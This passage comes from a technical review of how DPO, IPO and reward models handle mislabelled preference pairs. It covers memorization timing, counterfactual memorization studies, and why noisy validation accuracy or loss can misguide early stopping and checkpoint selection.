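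The AUROC also doesn't show that any flipped pair recovered. If flipped pairs moved toward their wrong labels, but more slowly than correct pairs moved toward their right ones, their margins would still be lower on average. The standardization makes this easy to miss. Suppose the average margin is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0.5 is then one standard deviation below average. With equal starting weights and both $\tau$ values at 1, its flip weight is 0.79, even though the model ranks the pair as labelled.

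### Why the signal is indirect

The 0.731 comes from a run in which the method was already reversing labels it flagged as likely wrong. Correct reversals teach the model more of the true preference, which makes later flipped pairs easier to detect, while mistaken reversals would have the opposite effect. Plain DPO doesn't reverse labels, so its margins could separate flipped pairs from correctly labeled ones better or worse than the margins in this run.

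Extending the warm-up to 30% of training gave an AUROC of 0.734, almost the same as in the default run. This makes it less likely that early corrections created the separation. However, there was little early correction to remove, since the first 20% of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction weight in the default run. Both runs also corrected labels for most of their length, and the AUROC accumulates flip weights over the whole run. A cleaner test would compute the weights throughout training but never use them to correct labels.

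Training also lasted only one epoch, so each flip weight reflects what the model had learned from other pairs, as a first-epoch loss does in a reward model. The flip weights can therefore show that noisy training taught a preference that generalizes to new pairs, which supports the first half of the order claim, but they can't show whether the model would later memorize the flipped labels.

A check on 8,000 held-out pairs supports the same reading. For a model trained without added flips, the flip weight predicted whether an independent reward model disagreed with the recorded label, with an AUROC of 0.779. The two models could share some biases, but neither was trained on those labels.

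Evidence on the warm-up itself is mixed. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing both the warm-up and the confidence gate lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, which kept the gate, win rates were 57.9% with no warm-up, 58.3% with the default settings, 64.4% with a 15% warm-up and 59.1% with a 30% warm-up. These results show no steady trend, and repeated runs of the method varied by 1.5 to 7 points depending on the benchmark. The gate may matter more than the warm-up, in which case the drop in the first test is weak evidence about how early DPO's judgements become reliable.

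The researchers also tested intermediate checkpoints on HH-RLHF. Every method's responses eventually got worse, but PLC-DPO's declined later than the others'. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. Although this pattern resembles the peak claim, the researchers attribute the decline to the training responses, which were worse than what the starting model could already write. Even correctly labelled pairs would then teach the model to imitate poor answers. PLC-DPO may have done better because it corrects labels, because it makes weaker updates on uncertain pairs, or both. Measuring how much of the decline came from wrong labels would require a comparison with training on unflipped labels.

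### Wrong or merely hard?

A pair whose margin grows slowly could be mislabelled, or it could be correct but difficult. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that models learn preference pairs in a consistent order across training runs, and that including overly difficult pairs made alignment worse for four language models on two datasets. We can't tell from this consistency alone why a pair is learned slowly, because flipped labels and subtle comparisons both persist across runs.

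The same study offers a better clue, because the difficulty a model could handle depended on its capacity. A more capable model should fit a hard but correct pair sooner, but should at first contradict a flipped label more strongly. So at least some of the slow pairs were probably correctly labeled but hard for the model. Repeating the comparison between model sizes on pairs with known flips would be a useful test, provided it ended before the larger model began to memorize.

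Im and Li (2024) also showed theoretically, in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, that DPO tends to prioritize behaviours whose preferred and rejected responses are easier to distinguish. If a dataset mixes a conspicuous preference, such as politeness, with a subtle one, such as sound reasoning, the model can take much longer to learn from correct pairs about reasoning. Stopping early would then favour politeness even if every label were correct.

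Ties cause similar confusion. *PLC-DPO* tested a trained model on a dataset in which 30% of the pairs had responses with equal scores. The average tie weight was only slightly higher for these pairs (0.094) than for the others (0.084). The average flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the tied pairs and 0.127 for the others. The margin signal therefore treated many ties as partly flipped, although neither order was wrong.

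The margin of a correctly labeled pair can even fall steadily because of the other pairs in the dataset. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, and scored the same held-out pairs after each stage. They flipped no labels. The table shows the share of held-out pairs with positive margins after the first stage.

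| Dataset and first objective | Accuracy on that objective | Accuracy on the other objective |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0% | 38.1% (helpfulness) |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1% | 41.1% (harmlessness) |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 51.2% (coherence) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6% | 51.4% (helpfulness) |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 85.1% | 84.3% (honesty) |

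After training on harmlessness in HH-RLHF, the model's margins favored the rejected response in about 62% of helpfulness pairs. A method that treats low margins as a sign of wrong labels would have flagged most of these pairs. One stage of training on helpfulness then raised accuracy on the helpfulness pairs to 57.8%, so the model could learn many of them once it had examples. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, after training on instruction following, the model ranked honesty pairs almost as well as the pairs it had trained on.

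These results fit the earlier argument that the direction in which a pair first moves depends on how its gradient overlaps with those of other pairs. They also show that this direction is weak evidence of whether the pair's label is correct. In a dataset made up mostly of harmlessness comparisons, a correctly labeled helpfulness pair and a harmlessness pair with a flipped label could both first move against their labels.

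Bhandari and colleagues found little direct opposition between the objectives' gradients. The average cosine between them ranged from −0.007 to 0.028 across eight orderings, with five to eight measurements per run. They suggest that drift or unequal signal strength better explains the forgetting. But small cosines can matter over hundreds of updates, and both HH-RLHF runs had slightly negative ones. In those runs, accuracy on the first objective fell by 5.6 and 10.7 percentage points during the second stage.

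The study also sorted pairs into quarters by their margin after the first stage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, the helpfulness pairs with the highest margins lost the most. In UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest margins gained the most. A pair with a high margin at one checkpoint may therefore be among those that change most later, depending on what the model trains on next. The study compared only the ends of stages, so it can't show the order in which pairs changed within a stage. It also had no labels known to be flipped, so it can't separate wrong pairs from hard ones.

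### What a growing margin hides

The mean margin can rise while the model loses correct rankings. Bhandari and colleagues trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF. During harmlessness training, the mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of helpfulness pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The mean rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed reversals on others.

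An individual margin has a different limitation. It depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts the probability of the rejected one to a thousandth of its original value. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is

$$0.1 \times (\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.001) \approx 0.62.$$

This lowers the DPO loss, and the pair is ranked as labelled, but the model is now half as likely to write the preferred response.

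Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related tendencies in DPO: the rejected response's probability falls sharply, training loses its ability to make the chosen response more likely, and probability spreads to responses that are neither chosen nor rejected in the data. They demonstrated the pattern with a small network that chose among ten responses to four prompts. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely as training continued, and probability shifted to responses outside the preference data.

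The probability of good responses rose and then fell even though every label in the experiment was correct. This curve looks like early learning followed by memorization, but it is not evidence that a model has begun to memorize flipped pairs.

Yan and colleagues explain the effect by comparing gradients. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $\pi_-$ is $\pi_+/\pi_-$ times as large as the gradient with respect to $\pi_+$, with the opposite sign. If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient with respect to $\pi_-$ is 100 times as large. They contrast this with reward models, where the two scores receive equal and opposite gradients.

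The imbalance depends on measuring change in raw probabilities, though. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's two gradients are also equal and opposite, at $\mp\beta\,\sigma(-z)$. If each response had its own independent logit, the number that a softmax converts into a probability, a DPO step would raise the chosen logit by some $\delta$ and lower the rejected one by the same amount. The chosen response's log-probability would then change by about

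$$\delta\,(1 - \pi_+ + \pi_-),$$

which is never negative. The gradient ratio alone therefore can't explain why chosen responses become less likely.

The model uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities of both responses. Yan and colleagues note that two responses to one prompt often share many tokens and patterns, so making one less likely can also make the other less likely. The softmax adds to the problem in longer responses. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely token, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely token in that position, which may not be from the chosen response. This effect is strongest for responses that the model would rarely have written itself.

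That last point matches their results in mathematics. They trained Baichuan2-13B on pairs of solutions and had GPT-4 grade its answers. The share of answers receiving the top grade rose from 32.2% before training to 37.1% after DPO on pairs of the model's own solutions. It fell to 26.8% after DPO on pairs from outside sources, in which reference solutions were chosen over those of a weaker model. The labels on the outside pairs were probably mostly right, yet training on them made the 13B model worse at producing good solutions. A 33B model improved with both kinds of pairs, from 44.5% to 46.6% with outside pairs and to 47.5% with its own.

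This changes what recovery and memorization mean for flipped pairs. When a DPO model recovers a flipped pair, the worse response may have lost probability faster than the better one. When it memorizes the pair, it may mainly suppress the better response without making the worse one much more likely. The recovered fraction would accurately reflect how the model ranks the two responses in both cases, but it would not show what the model now writes instead.

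A positive margin also need not reverse the reference model's ranking of the two responses. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin must exceed 0.8 to reverse the ranking, so the pair's loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.37. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than half of the pairs that the reference model had misranked. The DPO-trained model Zephyr-7B gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from one validation set, although perfect training could have reached about 99%. Length partly explains the low figure, since preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. Adjusting for length raised it to 54%.

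This inertia affects flipped labels as well as correct ones. If the reference model already assigns the better response a much higher probability, training on a flipped label must close that gap before it reverses the model's ranking. A flipped pair can therefore count as memorized by its DPO margin while the model still assigns the better response a higher probability. Some of the apparent resistance to wrong labels is thus a general resistance to changing the reference model's rankings, which also keeps correct labels from fixing its mistakes.

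The same study found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a baseline's) rose and fell together while the model stayed close to the reference, but moved in opposite directions when it was further away. Accuracy on stored pairs can therefore be a reasonable guide to win rate early in training but a poor one later, when memorization becomes a concern.

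Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with reward-model training over two epochs, using Baichuan2-33B and pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs fluctuated more under DPO. They report that DPO's accuracy improved much more slowly after the second epoch, and take this as a sign of overfitting. But accuracy was still improving, and the held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so a model that learned the annotators' shared mistakes would score better on this test.

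### How much less is known about IPO

The evidence for DPO includes a record of changes during training with known flips and a margin signal from a run with flipped pairs, though neither measures the recovered fraction in plain DPO. There is less evidence for IPO. Im and Li trained IPO models at several noise rates, as did Qu and colleagues, but both groups measured only finished models. Their results do not show whether IPO fits correct pairs first, when it starts to memorize flipped ones, or whether clean accuracy peaks in between.

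Comparisons of DPO and IPO without flipped labels add little evidence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to change its answer only when another source's stated reliability exceeded the model's own confidence. With correct labels and training to convergence, the DPO version made the right decision 85% of the time and the IPO version 86%. The gradients of the two losses differ most on pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label, and such pairs are much rarer when the labels are correct.

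The earlier gradient comparison predicts that IPO should memorize random flips sooner than DPO, but the comparison uses a simplified example. In practice, a language model's features overlap, and developers tune the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each loss, so the difference could shrink or disappear.

Early learning would be easier to test for under IPO than under DPO in one respect, because IPO's loss, unlike DPO's, gives the margin a finite target. With 20% random flips, an IPO model that has learned only the shared preference should give flipped pairs a labelled margin near −0.3, while one that has memorized them should give a margin near +0.5. The margins of the flipped training pairs at a few IPO checkpoints could therefore show how far memorization had gone. Im and Li's setup already contains known flips, three losses and a second epoch in which memorization could begin.

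## What models memorize from preference data

"Memorization" refers to three different things in work on preference data. A model can fit a flipped label, as happens in the late phase of the early-learning pattern. It can fit a pair only because it trained on that pair, whether the label is right or wrong. It can also learn a shortcut that works in one dataset, such as favouring the longer answer.

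Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and prefers the reply "Lima" to three paragraphs about the city. The label is correct, but a model that has learned the shortcut of favouring long answers may fit it only by memorizing the pair. The shortcut doesn't depend on any one pair and also helps on held-out pairs from the same dataset, so ordinary validation won't expose it. Early stopping might keep the model from fitting flipped labels, but it could also keep the model from learning correct exceptions like this one. It also can't remove a shortcut the model has already learned.

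### The one-epoch rule

The usual advice is to train a reward model for a single epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, gave an early reason. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch, because the same response could appear in up to eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy and loss.

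This suggests that the number of separate updates on the same response matters, not just the number of epochs. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which describes a dataset of human feedback and edits, reports a similar precaution. Pairs that shared an edited response went into the same batch, and training stopped after one epoch even though the dataset was small.

*Command A*, Cohere's 2025 technical report on a language model, describes the most severe case. Cohere found that its reward models memorized heavily and that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. It therefore trained them for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then at a lower learning rate on about 350,000 different, higher-quality samples.

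Cohere also used soft labels, which give a probability instead of a definite winner. The most trusted pairs got 0.999 and trusted ties got 0.5. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 6.9 for the most trusted pairs and 0 for ties, so training doesn't push any pair's margin up forever. The collapse is evidence that repetition can do harm, but the technical report gives no figures for it and doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether flipped pairs were the cause.

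Other groups have trained for longer without trouble. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. They listed the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight had trained for two epochs. Because these were the best of many runs, they show that a second epoch can work, not that it usually does. Training the reward models for extra epochs also did not inherently harm the language models later trained against them. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) reports that a third epoch of a direct preference method brought no further improvement, a much milder outcome than a collapse.

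Repetition can even help when a model learns from example responses instead of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised model for 16 epochs. Its validation loss worsened after the first, but human ratings of its responses improved. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar benefit for long worked solutions. After 16 epochs, the models had memorized their training examples almost perfectly, and their accuracy on other tasks was still rising. One likely reason for the difference is that a memorized example is usually a good response, whereas a preference label may record a choice the same person would not make again.

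### Five epochs with little loss

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide a clear exception to the one-epoch rule. They trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). In most experiments they stopped after one or two epochs, when held-out accuracy stopped improving. To study training dynamics, they continued for five epochs, and accuracy still did not fall significantly.

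Part of the contrast with other results may come from the choice of measure, because overfitting can raise held-out loss without lowering accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, but the loss also depends on its size. If a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin is 1 in size, its average loss is 0.61. If more training stretches every margin to 4, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss doubles to 1.22, well above the 0.69 from guessing.

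The models may also have memorized very little. Singhal and colleagues averaged each training pair's margin over epochs two to five and found that most averages were close to zero. A model that has barely fitted its training pairs has had little chance to lose accuracy by fitting the mislabeled ones.

When the margin was large, the models mostly scored the longer response higher. When a large margin went against the label, the label nearly always favoured the shorter response.

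A model that learns to prefer longer responses can also keep its held-out accuracy stable, because the same shortcut works on the held-out pairs. Always choosing the longer response gives the right answer for 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The standard reward model scored 61.5% on WebGPT. After the researchers removed pairs until neither longer nor shorter responses had an advantage, a new model trained on the remaining pairs scored 52.6%, though it also had less training data.

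Clean labels may matter as well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained reward models with 44 million parameters for five epochs on noise-free labels, and their validation loss varied only slightly. The models' small size may also have limited memorization, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect repeated training on the same data to be more harmful when labels are random.

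### One unlucky comparison

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains overfitting with a three-armed bandit, a problem with three options, or arms, that each have a reward. We can think of the arms as three responses to one prompt. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they prefer arm 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, but arms 1 and 3 only once.

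The thousand comparisons fix the gap between arms 1 and 2 near its true value. The single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring arm 3. If it does, the loss keeps falling however far the score of arm 3 rises above that of arm 1. A policy that picks the highest-scoring arm would then pick arm 3, which has no value.

In the other 73% of cases, the model correctly ranks arm 1 first, but the gap grows without limit. The model's predicted probability that people choose arm 1 approaches 1, although they choose the other arm 27% of the time. Its expected loss on new comparisons therefore also grows without limit.

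Ordinary randomness in people's choices is enough to cause this, even without annotator error. It can easily happen in a large dataset, where many responses appear in only one or two comparisons. If each of ten arms with a reward of 0 is compared with arm 1 once, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them wins.

Zhu and colleagues then prove why brief training helps. If all arms start with equal scores, one step of gradient descent gives

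$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') \;\propto\; \big[n_+(a) - n_-(a)\big] - \big[n_+(a') - n_-(a')\big],$$

where $n_+$ is the number of comparisons that an arm won and $n_-$ the number that it lost. Suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of the thousand comparisons and loses its only comparison with arm 3. The net totals are 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. After one step, the model ranks arm 1 far above arm 3, against the only label it has for that pair.

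This is the early-learning pattern in a very small preference dataset. It happens because both kinds of comparison involve arm 1, so their gradients overlap (with a cosine of 0.5), and the thousand comparisons outweigh the one. If training continues in small steps, the model quickly learns 90% of the gap between arms 1 and 2, but it takes roughly a hundred times as long for the unlucky comparison to move arm 3 into first place.

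However, brief training discounts rare evidence whether or not it is misleading, because an arm's score after one step depends on how often it has won as well as how good it is. An excellent response that won its only comparison would also have a net total of 1 and rank far below arm 1. Rare comparisons are also more dangerous in the bandit than in a language model, because the bandit's arms have no features in common, while a language model can score an unfamiliar response by its resemblance to others.

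Zhu and colleagues found similar overfitting in language models. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and sampled labels for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit these labels after one or two epochs. On a second dataset, the TL;DR summaries, accuracy fell much less, but the training method still significantly affected the true reward of language models optimized against the reward models.

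These results fit the peak claim but don't establish it, because Zhu and colleagues did not do a comparison run with noiseless labels. The results also don't test the order claim, because the researchers did not track the labels that favoured the worse response separately from the rest.

Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as training proceeds. After each epoch, it replaces each label $y$ with a mixture of the old label and the probability $p$ that the model now gives to it:

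$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta p.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how fast the labels change and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value they used for language models, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.3 drops from 1 to 0.51 after the first epoch, which is almost a tie. A label that the model already agrees with, at a probability of 0.9, drops only to 0.93.

In their experiments, test loss kept falling with this method. The method relies on the model's early judgements being mostly right, which is another form of the order claim. It also depends on timing, because in the bandit the procedure can only stop changing the scores when every arm has the same score.

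### Comparing models that did and didn't train on a pair

A model that agrees with a label may have memorized it, or may have reached the same answer from other pairs. Counterfactual memorization separates the two by comparing models that trained on the pair with models that didn't. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, define it for a preference pair as

$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big]}_{\text{seen score}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{held-out score}}.$$

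If models trained on a pair give its label an average probability of 0.95 and models not trained on it give 0.40, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.55. If the second group gives 0.90, the value is 0.05, because models predict the label almost as well without training on the pair.

As described in the background section, a model that has memorized nothing still agrees with some flipped labels by mistake. The held-out score for a flipped pair measures this ordinary error, so subtracting it leaves the effect of training on the wrong label.

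Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets in which people rated responses in their own conversations. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, all with responses from one model. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They kept all of a user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes.

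Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, but training ran for three epochs to make memorization easier to study. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the models had memorized individual pairs.

They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here about 2% of the total. Most of the earlier studies they review found that such methods lead to less memorization than full training, so full training might show larger effects. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and slightly more memorization.

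### Which pairs the models memorized

Most pairs had high scores whether or not the models had trained on them, and pairs with high counterfactual memorization were rare. To find out how those pairs differed from the rest, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each pair's scores from features of the responses and users. The table shows the average size of each feature group's contribution to the predictions.

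| Feature group | PRISM, seen | PRISM, held out | Community, seen | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly users preferred the chosen response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | n/a | n/a |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| User background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

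The strength of the user's preference mattered much more for training pairs than for held-out ones. The models fitted training pairs especially well when the user had a clear favourite, but on held-out pairs in PRISM a clear favourite helped little, except in extreme cases. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that a good reward model would handle clear cases with general rules and memorize only difficult ones.

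The training setup may explain part of this result. For PRISM, the loss included the strength of the user's preference, so training treated these pairs differently from the start. For Community Alignment, the researchers estimated the strength from cases where several users judged the same responses. The model's probabilities for the two possible labels must add up to one, so it can't fit both choices when two users disagree. Contested pairs would therefore have low seen scores even if the model had plenty of capacity to memorize them.

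In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which model wrote a response. The reward models never saw the names of the models, but they could detect differences in style. They learned to favour the style of models that users usually liked, and had to memorize many of the cases where users preferred a response from a less popular model. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorized many pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all these users came from a second round of recruitment, so the researchers think the reward models had learned patterns from how the dataset was built.

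On held-out pairs, the models also tended to favour longer responses and ones that complied with the request. They mostly had to train on the exceptions to fit them. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorize PRISM pairs in which users preferred a refusal.

### What this means for early learning

These results support one part of the early-learning account. Reward models learn rules that carry over to new pairs, and they fit many exceptions only by training on them. The fall in validation accuracy after the first epoch also resembles the early peak that the account predicts. But Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization only at the end of training, so they can't show that the models learned the rules before the exceptions. They also flipped no labels, and their validation labels came from the same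 kind of users as the training labels, so we can't attribute the fall to wrong labels.

The results conflict with the assumption that the pairs models memorize are mostly mislabelled. The models memorized pairs on which users had a strong preference, and those labels are probably among the more reliable. They also memorized pairs in which users had good reason to prefer a short answer or a refusal. A mislabelled pair and a correctly labelled exception both contradict the general rule, so a model may fit both only later in training.

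Longer training could help with some pairs and harm others. Once the shared margin stops growing, the pairs that contradict it produce the largest gradients, whether their labels are right or wrong. If training stops before the model fits these pairs, the model avoids learning some wrong labels, but it keeps its preference for long and compliant answers and may never learn when a refusal is better.

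## Early stopping and checkpoint selection

Even if clean accuracy peaks during preference training, developers cannot observe the peak directly because they don't know the true labels. They still have to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The one-epoch rule avoids this choice by fixing the stopping time in advance, but it works well only if the peak comes near the end of the first epoch. Other approaches rely on one of five signals.

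| Signal | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | How well the margins of held-out pairs fit their labels, including the size of the margins | Margins grow faster than the labels justify, even if the ranking improves |
| Validation accuracy | The share of held-out pairs that the model ranks as labelled | Label errors depend on content, or there are too few pairs |
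| Mean margin | The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses | A few pairs gain a lot while others reverse, or the model memorizes flipped pairs |
| Likelihood of chosen responses | Whether training has made the chosen responses more or less probable | Many of the chosen responses are really the worse ones |
| Judged win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's own responses to a baseline's | The judge has biases, such as a taste for length, or sees too few prompts |

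Only the win rate depends on what the model now writes. The other four usually come from scoring stored responses, which is cheaper.

### Accuracy on noisy validation pairs

Validation pairs usually come from the same annotators as the training pairs, so they contain the same kinds of error. Suppose each validation label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and a checkpoint has clean accuracy $a$. The checkpoint agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

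$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

At a noise rate of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, checkpoints with clean accuracies of 80% and 70% score 65% and 60% on noisy labels. The better checkpoint still scores higher, as it would at any noise rate below one half, but the gap has halved.

A smaller gap takes more validation pairs to detect. When two checkpoints score the same pairs, only the pairs that they rank in opposite orders can separate them. Let $D$ be the share of such pairs and $g$ the difference in clean accuracy. A flipped label changes which checkpoint gets credit for a disputed pair, but the pair is disputed either way, so $D$ doesn't depend on the noise. For the measured gap to equal two standard errors, the number of pairs has to be roughly

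$$n \approx \frac{4D}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2 g^2}.$$

If the checkpoints with 80% and 70% clean accuracy disagree on 20% of pairs, separating them by two standard errors takes about 80 correctly labelled pairs, or 320 pairs at 25% noise. Neighbouring checkpoints are much harder to separate. If they differ by 1 percentage point and disagree on 5% of pairs, it takes 2,000 correctly labelled pairs, 8,000 pairs at 25% noise, or 50,000 at 40% noise. At two standard errors, the better checkpoint scores higher in a single comparison about 98% of the time. Choosing among twenty checkpoints is less reliable, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

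The peak in accuracy is easier to find when the later drop is large. This helps explain why 1,000 noisy images were enough to find it in Baygorrea and Gomes' digit experiments, where accuracy eventually fell by at least 12 points. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models lost only 2 or 3 points, so their peak would be harder to find.

The formula fails when errors depend on content. If $\varepsilon_x$ is the flip probability of a pair, $\bar\varepsilon$ is its average, and $a_x$ is 1 when the checkpoint ranks that pair correctly and 0 otherwise, then

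$$\text{measured accuracy} = \bar\varepsilon + (1-2\bar\varepsilon)\,a - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_x, a_x).$$

The last term raises a checkpoint's measured accuracy when it misranks the same pairs that annotators mislabel. Suppose that one response is flattering in a tenth of the pairs, and that annotators mislabel 70% of those pairs but only 10% of the others. Two checkpoints both rank 75% of the ordinary pairs correctly. The earlier one also ranks 70% of the flattery pairs correctly, while the later one has learned to favor flattery and ranks only 20% of them correctly. Clean accuracy falls from 74.5% to 69.5%, yet measured accuracy rises from 67.2% to 69.2%. Adding more validation pairs from the same annotators would only make selecting the worse checkpoint more likely.

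### Why validation loss can choose a different checkpoint

Noise affects loss differently, because loss depends on the size of each margin as well as its sign. For the logistic loss used by DPO and reward models, reversing a label whose true-order margin is $m$ changes the loss from $f(m)$ to $f(-m) = f(m) + m$. For IPO, the change is $2m$. Under independent flips, the expected validation loss is therefore

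$$\text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,\bar m \ \text{ (DPO, reward models)}, \qquad \text{clean loss} + 2\varepsilon\,\bar m \ \text{ (IPO)},$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean true-order margin. The extra term penalizes a model for being confidently right, so noisy loss and clean loss can rank checkpoints in opposite orders. Here is an example under the logistic loss, with all margins in a checkpoint equal in size.

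| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of every margin | 1 | 2 |
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Clean loss | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Measured accuracy, 25% flips | 60% | 65% |
| Measured loss, 25% flips | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Checkpoint B is better by clean accuracy, clean loss and measured accuracy, but worse by measured loss. Both measured losses are above 0.69, the loss of an untrained DPO model, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest measured validation loss would choose the untrained model over either checkpoint.

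*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trained several language models with DPO on UltraFeedback, without flipping any labels, and compared each model's responses with those of its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test instructions. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates. Growing margins could produce this pattern even with perfect labels, and the natural errors in UltraFeedback would add to it.

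Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an effective remedy, partly because developers can't monitor response quality during training, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that evaluation loss is a poor guide to when to stop. They measured the win rate at each epoch themselves, and a developer could do the same with saved checkpoints. This takes more work than measuring loss, since the model has to write responses and a judge has to compare them. The best win rates they report also have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so it is hard to tell which of two checkpoints is better when their win rates are only a few points apart. A developer who selects a checkpoint by win rate also needs prompts that weren't used for the selection to estimate how good the chosen model is.

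### Selecting by margin, ranking or chosen reward

Three recent studies used other rules to choose their DPO or IPO models. None of them added flipped labels, so they show how the signals behave in ordinary training but not whether the signals can detect memorization.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, selected the checkpoint with the largest reward margin, which is the gap between the rewards of accepted and rejected responses. They used an on-policy form of DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses to train on. In each of 2,000 rounds, a small language model wrote 128 responses and an oracle sorted them into 64 labelled pairs. The oracle, another language model, always marked the response it gave the higher probability as accepted. The margin widened at first. Later it shrank abruptly because the model had begun to repeat a few near-identical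 high-reward sentences, leaving little difference between the two responses in a pair.

This peak exists because the pairs change as the model changes. In ordinary DPO the responses are fixed, so the margin can keep growing after the text the model generates has collapsed. Memorizing a flipped pair also raises its labelled margin. On a fixed noisy dataset, choosing the checkpoint with the largest training margin would therefore tend to favour the one that has memorized the most.

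In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) chose checkpoints by validation ranking for both IPO and DPO. They held out a quarter of each data source's training pool and trained for up to three epochs. For each held-out pair, they computed how much each response's average log-probability per token had changed since the start of that training stage. They kept the checkpoint with the largest share of pairs in which the preferred response had gained more than the rejected one.

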